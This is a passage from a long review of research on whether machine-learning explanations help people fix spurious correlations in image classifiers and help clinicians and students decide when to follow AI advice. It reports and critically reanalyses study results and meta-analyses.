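| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Enouen and Galhotra report an improvement of "up to 26%", by which they mean percentage points. On the birds, the post-hoc model's accuracy on the worst group rose from 25.8% to 51.9%, which is still hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The result also varied greatly between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. The other three gains were between 4.8 and 7.5 points.

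It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the students. The researchers compared CBDebug with Learning from Failure, which uses no human feedback and gives more weight to training images that a deliberately biased model classifies poorly. It raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy to 75.4% on the birds and 56.0% on the cats and dogs. These gains were about half of CBDebug's on the birds and three-quarters on the cats and dogs. The study also had no group that used heatmaps to identify the fault, so it can't show that concepts are a better starting point than heatmaps for a repair.

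In another test, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo replaced the students and judged the post-hoc model's concepts by name. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was 58.3% on the birds and 87.5% on the cats and dogs, about the same as with the students. The researchers then used the language model on portraits in which hair colour was correlated with gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

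Even an old language model could do this job because its prompt contained a simple rule: a concept is spurious if it is not a physical attribute of the object. For example, a beach is clearly not part of a bird. The students had no rule this precise for the post-hoc model and agreed on only about half of its concepts, compared with 97.9% of PIP-Net's concepts for the birds. Like the rule in *Salient ImageNet*, the language model's rule suits naming objects but not judging danger near railway tracks.

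### Noticing a difference without making better choices

The students only had to mark concepts and the program handled the other steps, whereas a developer with a heatmap has to work out what it implies. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested whether people with machine-learning experience could do this.

In the first task, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one on mislabelled images, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. After studying 32 examples, participants chose which network was more likely to be right about new images and which they would deploy in several situations. In the second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer.

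Some participants saw real heatmaps. Others saw ideal "oracle" heatmaps, which the researchers drew by simple rules so that the pattern of highlights would indicate the right answer. Within each group, some people saw heatmaps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the test images.

| Heatmap | Choosing between networks | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
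| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence that heatmaps are useless, because the reported percentages imply only about six people per group. The oracle may well have raised scores by ten points, which a study this small could not confirm. Still, a picture designed to give the answer away should have produced scores well above 76%.

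In their written descriptions, five of the 12 people with the oracle in the first task mentioned how one network reacted to cars and other vehicles, compared with one of the six without heatmaps. They had noticed the most important difference, but this did not clearly improve their choices. In the second task, the network never changed its answer when it had originally found no train or bus. Five of the six people without heatmaps described this simple pattern, but only three of the 24 with real heatmaps did. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a heatmap for every image concentrated on reading each one and so missed patterns across images.

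These results are compatible with those of Enouen and Galhotra, because nobody in this study tried to repair a network. They suggest that a repair tool should ask people for a judgement they can make easily, such as whether a beach is part of a bird, and let a program work out the consequences.

### How practitioners look for bugs

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) studied how model builders search for faults, first by interviewing 18 practitioners about how they would judge whether an image classifier was ready for use. Practitioners typically checked the accuracy for each class, looked through images and formed a hypothesis from a single image. They described possible faults with concepts such as "cactus" or "green". None used published automatic debugging methods, and most did not check their hypothesis properly.

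The researchers then built a tool with heatmaps, written lists of the features the model used, and a way to search for images by feature. They ran another 18 debugging sessions, each an hour long, with a classifier for ten bird species. They had chosen the training images to produce several faults. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus.

Participants found an average of 3.5 faults for which they could suggest a correction. Their suggestions were often specific. For example, the classifier had learned that pine grosbeaks are red, which is true only of the males, and several participants proposed making the yellow females a separate class. However, nobody retrained the classifier to see whether this would work, and the study had no comparison group without the tool.

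Participants mostly began with the classifier's errors. They tended to forget that a class with high accuracy might depend on the wrong features, and some found such faults only by chance. This is a serious weakness when searching for spurious correlations, because a classifier that identifies woodpeckers by the cactus is correct as long as every woodpecker sits on one. One participant decided early that the classifier relied too much on colour, found pictures that seemed to confirm it and stopped looking for other faults.

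Balayn and colleagues found that all but one participant preferred visual explanations, and experienced practitioners in particular kept to the heatmaps they knew. But a written list of features for the whole model let participants see "cactus" and "water" without starting from an error, and some quickly recognised these as poor ways to identify a bird. However, people sometimes took a rare feature on the list to be typical of the model.

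### How many concepts can a person review?

A list of concepts is less useful if it is too long to read carefully. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked online workers to mark which concepts were present in a photograph. With a list of 8 concepts, workers recognised 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per image. With 32 concepts, they recognised 56.8% and took 46 seconds. Their accuracy in predicting the model's output stayed at about 64%. Given a choice of explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of workers preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6% preferred 64.

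The researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based partly on what people preferred, and the marking task did not include longer lists. It also applies to someone who checks every concept in every image. The students in the CBDebug study reviewed each concept only once for the whole model, and they agreed on nearly all of PIP-Net's 100-plus concepts for the birds. Reviewing a model once may therefore allow a much longer list than explaining each of its decisions to a user.

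### Correction with less human help

People could do even less of the work if programs found and corrected the spurious features themselves. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five correction methods on small datasets in which the rarest combination of label and spurious feature usually had eight training images. Methods that use explanations generally did better than those that do not.

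The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, changes an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. Suppose a classifier meant to recognise smiling faces has learned to associate smiling with a bold watermark on the photograph. The method may make the watermark bolder on an unsmiling face until the classifier labels it "smiling". The teacher judges that the person is still not smiling, and the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. In one test of this kind, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 1.0% to 84.4%.

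In this study, the teacher was another network, trained on unbiased data. Such data would not normally be available, so in practice the teacher would have to be a human expert. The expert would not need to know about the watermark, but would have to make 4,000 judgements for a dataset of 1,000 images, because the program made four altered versions of each image. The method also failed on one set of tissue images, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

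The other four methods require knowing which training images contain the spurious feature. The researchers tried to identify these images automatically by grouping images with similar heatmaps, but standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups. They did better drawing the groups by hand on a plot of the images, but this worked reliably only when the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background. In one test with the watermark, they put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, and only six belonged there. They also knew which feature to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

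*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* describes an automatic search for spurious concepts, which picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. It also reports correcting a model without retraining. On the Waterbirds dataset, switching off background features inside a network raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell only from 98% to 95%. Switching off the same number of random features cut accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%. However, the researchers found the background features by comparing images they already knew had water or land backgrounds. The test therefore shows that a program can remove a known fault, but not whether it could have found and removed an unknown one.

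Someone who knows the subject has to review what the automatic search flags before a program removes anything, because the statistics alone cannot distinguish a misleading cue from a useful one. The search flags the bird feeder because the model relies on it even though feeders rarely appear with hummingbirds, and deleting it could make the classifier more reliable. But the search could flag a rare and genuine sign of a disease for the same reason. A medical model could then miss the patients who have that sign if it were deleted.

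## Clinicians who diagnose with explained AI advice

Doctors who use a diagnostic AI usually can't repair it, but they have to decide, one patient at a time, whether to follow its advice. An explanation could help them by showing whether the AI has detected a real sign of disease or responded to something irrelevant. Researchers have tested this with dermatologists, sonographers and hospital clinicians.

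### Named features of a skin lesion

Melanoma causes most skin cancer deaths, and an early melanoma can look much like a nevus, or harmless mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) argue that heatmaps explain either diagnosis poorly because a highlighted region may contain both a sign of melanoma and something irrelevant, such as a surgeon's pen mark.

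The researchers therefore built a system that names the features it detects. Fourteen dermatologists went through 3,611 magnified photographs of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, chose the relevant features from a fixed list and marked where they were. Black dots near the edge of a lesion were on the list for melanoma, for example, and a single pattern in a single colour was on the list for nevi. A ResNet-50 learned to detect these features, and the system diagnosed melanoma whenever it found at least two melanoma features. The network's training minimised

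$$L = L_{\text{features}} + 10\,L_{\text{location}}$$

where the first term measures errors in naming the features. The second grows as the Grad-CAM map for a feature overlaps less with the area the dermatologists had marked. Users saw the features listed in words and outlined on the photograph.

The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%. An ordinary network reached 80%, so naming the features did not reduce accuracy.

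In the main experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed lesions with only the AI's answer, and later with its explanation as well. Most had also diagnosed lesions without any help.

| | Alone | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis improved clinicians' accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding an explanation improved it by less than one more, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more often when they saw explanations. They also seemed to agree more often with its wrong diagnoses, but that estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. The explanations may therefore have made over-reliance considerably worse, and there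 is no sign that they helped clinicians catch errors.

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the effect on attitudes, reporting that explanations increased clinicians' trust in the AI by 17.52% and confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.25%. These percentages make the changes look larger than they were. The paper's average scores rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 out of 10 for trust and from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence, an increase of 3% to 4% in each case.

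The researchers probably averaged the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases. If one rating doubles from 2 to 4 and another halves from 4 to 2, the average change is +25%, although the average rating is still 3.

Clinicians' trust in the AI depended much more on whether they agreed with its diagnosis than on its explanation. Trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they did not. When both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians also trusted the AI somewhat more if it named the same features they had chosen. Such ratings partly measure how closely the AI's judgments match the clinician's, rather than how often the AI is right.

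The explained version also showed the AI's confidence in its answer, which the plain version did not, so even the small changes in clinicians' trust and confidence may not be due to the named features alone.

### Better diagnoses on a second look

The same group then tested an improved system in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). They showed only the explanation the system was most confident in, because they thought the longer lists in the earlier study might have confused people. They also raised the system's balanced accuracy to 86.5% on images similar to those used in training. On images from another clinic it reached 76.9%, about the same as an ordinary network.

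They achieved this by adding a separate output for the diagnosis, which could also learn from photographs without marked features. This probably made the explanations less faithful. In the 2024 system, the named features determined the diagnosis. The new system computes the features and the diagnosis separately from the same latent representation, so it can name a feature that had no influence on its diagnosis.

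Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions, seeing only the AI's answer. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions with both the answer and an explanation. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (statistically significant, p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The lesions were eight melanomas and eight nevi, so one more correct diagnosis raises a dermatologist's balanced accuracy by 6.25 points. The average gain was therefore less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

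A serious weakness of the study is that all the dermatologists saw the explanations in the second round. Chanda and colleagues think the first round had little influence on the second, citing studies of radiology to argue that doctors remember medical images poorly. But the dermatologists could have improved through practice without remembering any particular lesion. Showing half of them the explanations first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

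The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes, using a webcam for most and a more precise device for a group of 25. They counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one point.

| Average fixations per image | AI's diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists examined the screen more when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they had an explanation. This suggests they did not simply accept its advice. Explanations added two or three fixations, but perhaps only because they gave people more to look at. As the researchers acknowledge, an eye tracker can't show why someone looks at a point. When the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the rounds with and without explanations.

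The eye-tracking data also suggest that the dermatologists' results may have improved because they followed the AI more often. Out of 753 diagnoses in each round, they disagreed with the AI in 109 without explanations and 95 with them. If an AI is more accurate than its users, following it slightly more often will improve their results even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. This study did not measure trust, so it can't show whether the dermatologists followed the AI more because they trusted it more.

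The two studies also differ on who benefits. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience examining magnified images of skin gained slightly more from explanations, but in the 2025 study, improvement was unrelated to years of experience.

### Estimating the age of a fetus by resemblance

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), the task was to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. The model explains its estimates by resemblance, roughly as a person might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week one she has seen before.

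The researchers divided the period from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 ranges of about two weeks each. The model stores 65 prototypes, which are parts of training images. It measures how closely regions of a new scan resemble each prototype, multiplies the similarities by learned weights, and adds up the results to give each age range a score. The explanation shows the most important prototypes and highlights the matching regions.

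Reviewing 65 comparisons for every scan is impractical, so Nicolson and colleagues removed the smaller weights and trained the model further. The four most important prototypes then accounted for an average of 80% of the calculation behind an estimate, up from 42%.

Nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics took part. They examined 65 scans in each of three stages, at least a day apart: first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and explanation. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart. Here they had to judge by eye, a task nobody trains for, though they were as qualified for it as anyone.

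| | Alone | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate reduced the average error by almost eight days. Adding the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. Judging from the ten individual results, the explanation's true average effect could plausibly be anything from reducing the error by about 4.5 days to increasing it by about 1.7.

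The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days. The participants would therefore have done considerably better by copying its estimates than they did by combining its advice with their own judgement, even when that advice came with explanations.

Trust fell slightly and reliance rose slightly, but both changes could be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues had expected explanations to increase trust, which would increase reliance and so improve performance, but their results don't support this. After the study, participants were less comfortable with the idea of using such a model in their own work, with average agreement falling from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

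### Measuring appropriate reliance when the answer is a number

A yes-or-no answer is either right or wrong, but an estimate of age is usually wrong by at least a few days. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the model's error with the participant's own. Let *y* be the true age, *m* the model's estimate, $p_1$ the participant's estimate before any advice and $p_2$ her estimate afterwards. They define

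$$R = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |p_2-m| < |p_1-m|\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad B = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |m-y| < |p_1-y|\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*R* is 1 if the participant moved towards the model's estimate, and *B* is 1 if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate. Reliance is appropriate when *R* = *B*. Moving towards a worse estimate (*R* = 1, *B* = 0) is over-reliance, and not moving towards a better one (*R* = 0, *B* = 1) is under-reliance.

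Suppose a fetus is 200 days old. A sonographer first estimates 180 days, sees the model's estimate of 205 and changes hers to 195. The model was closer to the truth and she moved towards it, so her reliance was appropriate, regardless of how far she moved. The researchers measure that distance separately with the weight of advice, $(p_1-p_2)/(p_1-m)$, which is 15/25 = 0.6 here. Participants averaged 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant difference.

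The definition can count an improved answer as over-reliance. For example, a sonographer might first estimate 190 when the true value is 200, see the model's estimate of 215, and settle on 200. Her final answer is exactly right, but it still counts as over-reliance because the model's estimate was worse than her first one. Nicolson and colleagues make clear that they are judging whether it was reasonable to follow the model, not whether the final answer improved.

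A high score also doesn't prove that someone can tell good advice from bad. A person who always moves towards the model relies on it appropriately whenever it is closer to the truth than she is. Because this model is much more accurate than its users, she could score well without looking at the explanations. It would be more informative to compare how often people follow the model when it is more accurate than they are and when it is less accurate.

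With explanations, participants ignored good advice (under-reliance) about twice as often as they followed bad advice (over-reliance). An explanation that simply persuaded them to follow the model more often would therefore have helped.

### Why the readers responded differently

The average error doesn't show how widely the ten participants differed. With explanations, six became more accurate, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by 0.4 to 4.6 days.

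For some participants, the explanations seem to have served mainly as a reason to follow the model or not. One participant's answers fell within the model's age range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. This participant wrote that seeing which areas the model focused on had increased their trust. Another participant's agreement with the model dropped from 97% to 69% when explanations were added, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. The explanations had made this participant lose interest in the model's estimates and stop looking at them.

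This can't account for everyone. One person improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with the model only about a third of the time. Another agreed with it on every scan in both stages and wrote that proven accuracy was "as much explanation as I need".

Several participants could not see the resemblance the model had supposedly found. One wrote that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image", and another could not understand why some prototypes came from fetuses of a completely different age. Two patches can be similar in the model's latent representation without looking similar to a sonographer.

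Participants who rated the explanations more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between their ratings and the change in error). In Hase and Bansal's experiment, by contrast, ratings did not predict whether an explanation helped. Nicolson and colleagues could not predict who would benefit using what they knew beforehand, including participants' age, experience and opinions about AI. The study had only ten participants and no group that repeated the task without explanations, so it is unclear how many of the individual changes were due to the explanations.

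### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

The dermatologists and sonographers worked with models intended to be accurate. In an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a known fault.

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports that each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no AI for the first two patients, an AI's assessment for the next six, and advice from a hypothetical colleague for the last. The researchers randomly assigned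 226 participants to see heatmaps with the AI's assessments and 231 to see the assessments alone.

Some assessments came from ordinary models and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a heatmap for this model that highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

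Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| | AI's assessment | Assessment and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw heatmaps with the biased models scored about 64%. If the heatmaps had exposed the bias, clinicians should have ignored those models and scored close to 73%. Heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and the researchers found no significant protection. Heatmaps also raised accuracy nearly as much with the ordinary models (1.5 points) as with the biased ones (2.2), so there is little sign that they specifically helped clinicians detect a fault. Most of the loss came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

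This was a favourable test for heatmaps because the participants had enough medical training to know that pneumonia is not in the bones, and the highlighted location alone was enough to show the fault. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the explanations obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

A semantic explanation might have made the fault easier to notice. A clinician who sees a highlighted bone has to infer that the model is using the patient's age, and she may instead assume that the highlight is imprecise. If she saw the words "patient is over 80", she wouldn't have to infer it. This is a good reason to repeat the experiment with named concepts, which none of the participants saw. The closest evidence is from the dermatologists in 2024, who saw named features and showed no sign of rejecting wrong advice more often.

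Some clinicians may also have noticed the strange heatmaps but let the AI's assessment influence them anyway. Their task was to diagnose patients, not to evaluate a model, and six patients gave them little opportunity to learn how the model behaved. Their accuracy alone doesn't show whether they missed the fault or noticed it but failed to act on it. The experiment was an online survey, so clinicians may behave differently with real patients.

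### What the positive studies compared

A recent review looks more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) collected 51 studies in which users assessed explanations of medical images. Explanations increased trust in 24 of 33 assessments, and 23 of 34 studies reported better decisions. These counts do not isolate the effect of an explanation, mainly because some studies compared explained AI advice with the same advice unexplained, while others compared it with no AI at all.

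In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons assessed brain tumours on MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects on decisions. But the prediction accounted for 5.2 of the six percentage points, and the 0.8 points gained by adding the heatmap were not statistically significant.

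Counting studies also gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer evaluators. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. They cite none of the experiments by Chanda, Nicolson or Jabbour and their colleagues. The 51 studies had 861 participants in total, and Jabbour's experiment alone had more than half that number.

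The trust count has another problem, because more trust is an improvement only if the AI is reliable. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations helped protect people from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found that they made people more vulnerable to it, and the other two had mixed results or found no effect. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

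Ud Din and colleagues do find some support for explanations that show more than location. In one study, radiologists looking for prostate cancer on MRI scans rated heatmaps poorly and complained that they were inaccurate. In another, radiologists responded well to concept explanations and scored prostate MRI scans more accurately. However, the studies had only ten and seven participants and used different designs.

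The review's strongest evidence for counterfactual images is a randomised experiment in which 118 people understood and trusted them more than heatmaps. But those people were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence about clinicians. Another research group showed doctors similar past cases and raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The group designed the display to make doctors think for themselves, which may have helped as much as the cases did.

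### Explanations in routine care

Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments on stored images. Ud Din and colleagues found only four studies in real or nearly real clinical work. They say one of these showed that emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw an AI's heatmaps, but that description does not match the original paper.

*Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes the introduction of an AI at two emergency departments in California early in the pandemic. The AI coloured each chest X-ray according to the probability of pneumonia at every point. When the researchers asked physicians about 202 X-rays, the physicians said that the colours had contributed to their decisions in 41 cases (20%). Several reported ordering a coronavirus test because of the AI and getting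 a positive result.

The physicians reported changes, but the study can't show whether an explanation improves care. It had no comparison group, and the researchers did not measure diagnostic accuracy. The coloured map was also the AI's answer itself, not an explanation of a separate diagnosis.

In another of the four studies, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used an AI that explained its assessment of fetal ultrasound scans using anatomical landmarks and image quality. They judged the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases, but their ratings do not show that care improved. In a third study, diagnoses improved across three centres, but the review does not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the AI's answers.

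Large hospital studies of medical AI often leave out explanations. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI with dermatologists at several German centres, but did not test explanations or whether the AI changed how dermatologists treated patients.

There is no good evidence that adding explanations to an AI's advice improves diagnoses in routine care. Ud Din and colleagues found no randomised controlled trial of explanations in clinical use, no measurements of patient outcomes, and no study that followed clinicians over time. Testing for an improvement would require giving some clinicians an AI's answers and others the same answers with explanations, then following their decisions for real patients.

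The effect could well change as clinicians get to know a system. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia about software that warns of a patient's decline. The interviews suggested that explanations matter most for establishing initial trust, and less once clinicians know from experience whether the warnings are useful. The interviewees were not very concerned when two methods gave different explanations for the same warning, as long as the warning was accurate. But most had never used AI-based software of this kind at work, so they were predicting how they would behave.

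## What explanations add to the AI's answer alone

When people do better with explained AI advice, most of the gain may come from the AI's answer, as with the neurosurgeons who assessed brain tumours. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the answer.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list results from an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the fat content of meals. People were correct 46.5% of the time working alone and 74.0% of the time with explained advice. Those who saw only the AI's answer were correct 68.0% of the time, so the answer accounts for 21.5 of the 27.5 percentage points gained, and the explanations add the other 6.

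Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran an early experiment with all three groups. Each explanation was a rule stating which facts about a person had determined the AI's prediction. When people predicted whether someone had a high income, they were right 64% of the time on their own, 70% with the AI's answer, and 73% with both the answer and the rule. When they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, the figures were 63.7%, 63.9% and 60.0%. The researchers concluded that the AI's answers tended to help but that adding explanations did not help further.

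### One puzzle, three chances to answer

Another way to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's answer is to show them to the same person one after the other. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this with visual puzzles in which the solver picks the missing panel in a pattern of figures from eight candidates. The 27 participants, all master's students, earned money for each correct answer. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, and finally saw an explanation and could change it again.

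For half of the session, the answers came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a few lines of written reasoning. For the other half, they came from a network trained on such puzzles, with a heatmap showing which parts of the image changed the network's score when covered.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
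| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People's accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer, then levelled off. Their confidence stayed flat until they saw the explanation, when it rose (p = 0.010) even though their answers were no more accurate than before.

The researchers also looked at 206 cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that the explanations helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

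No participant got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so the extra time alone may have raised confidence. People who have already reconsidered an answer once may also be reluctant to do so again, which would hide some of an explanation's benefit. With only 27 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

A second experiment avoided the repeated answers by having each of 100 students work either alone or with one kind of AI help. The four groups with help saw the AI's answer alone, the answer with a heatmap, the answer with written reasoning, or the answer with the AI's probability for each candidate. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the groups with help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four groups. So there is no evidence that either the heatmap or the written reasoning worked better than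 the other. That comparison is rough, though, because the two kinds of explanation came from different models and accompanied different sets of puzzles.

Written reasoning may have made the AI's errors harder to catch. When the AI was wrong, people who read its reasoning found the right solution 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The differences in catching errors were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

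### An exception with law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 students multiple-choice verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| Help | Correct answers | Errors of the AI that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
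| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

The explanations helped substantially. People who had them followed the AI's correct answers more often and corrected more of its errors, which let them outperform the AI itself. The researchers suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual puzzles, where people have to translate the words back into shapes.

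Another possible reason is that ChatGPT was prompted to write a sentence or two about each answer option and how it related to the argument. These comments help with the question itself, and a reader could use them to reject the AI's choice. They need not reveal anything about how the AI reached that choice.

The result needs replicating because each group had only 20 people. An earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues used the same type of question and the same expert explanations. According to Schemmer and colleagues, people in that experiment scored 69.5% when they saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and between 68.0% and 70.0% with the expert explanations.

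### Persuasive explanations

A language model can argue for any answer it gives, so how persuasively it writes could affect people's decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 online participants. Each participant judged either whether a person's income exceeded a threshold or whether a school student would pass a class. All four groups saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three also saw its explanation, written in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. After each decision, participants found out whether they had been right.

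The researchers expected persuasive language to increase reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Reliance rose, but the increase was significant only for the neutral explanations. It seemed to shrink with the most extreme language, which people may have found unconvincing.

More reliance on a fairly accurate AI ought to help. In a task with two options, the change in a person's accuracy is

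$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = a\,\Delta_{\text{right}} - (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, and $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ are the changes in how often the person follows right and wrong advice. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. If explanations made people follow both kinds of advice five percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, the increase on wrong advice would have to be more than twice the increase on right advice.

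An exploratory analysis pointed in that direction. People who saw only the prediction were noticeably more likely to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so people became less discerning. But the analysis was unplanned, and a two-point gain in accuracy would be hard to detect in groups of this size. The safer conclusion is that the explanations made people agree with the AI more, with no sign that they got better at judging when to agree.

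### Two meta-analyses

Experiments differ in their tasks and participants, so researchers have also combined their results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Every study measured how often people made the right decision and assigned different people to different kinds of help.

To put the studies on one scale, a meta-analysis divides each difference between groups by the spread of individual scores:

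$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explained}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is a group's average score and *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores. If *s* is 10 percentage points, which is typical of these experiments, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of five points.

| | Meta-analysis of 2022 | Meta-analysis of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 9 | 27 |
| Explained advice against no help | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
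| Explained advice against the AI's answer alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

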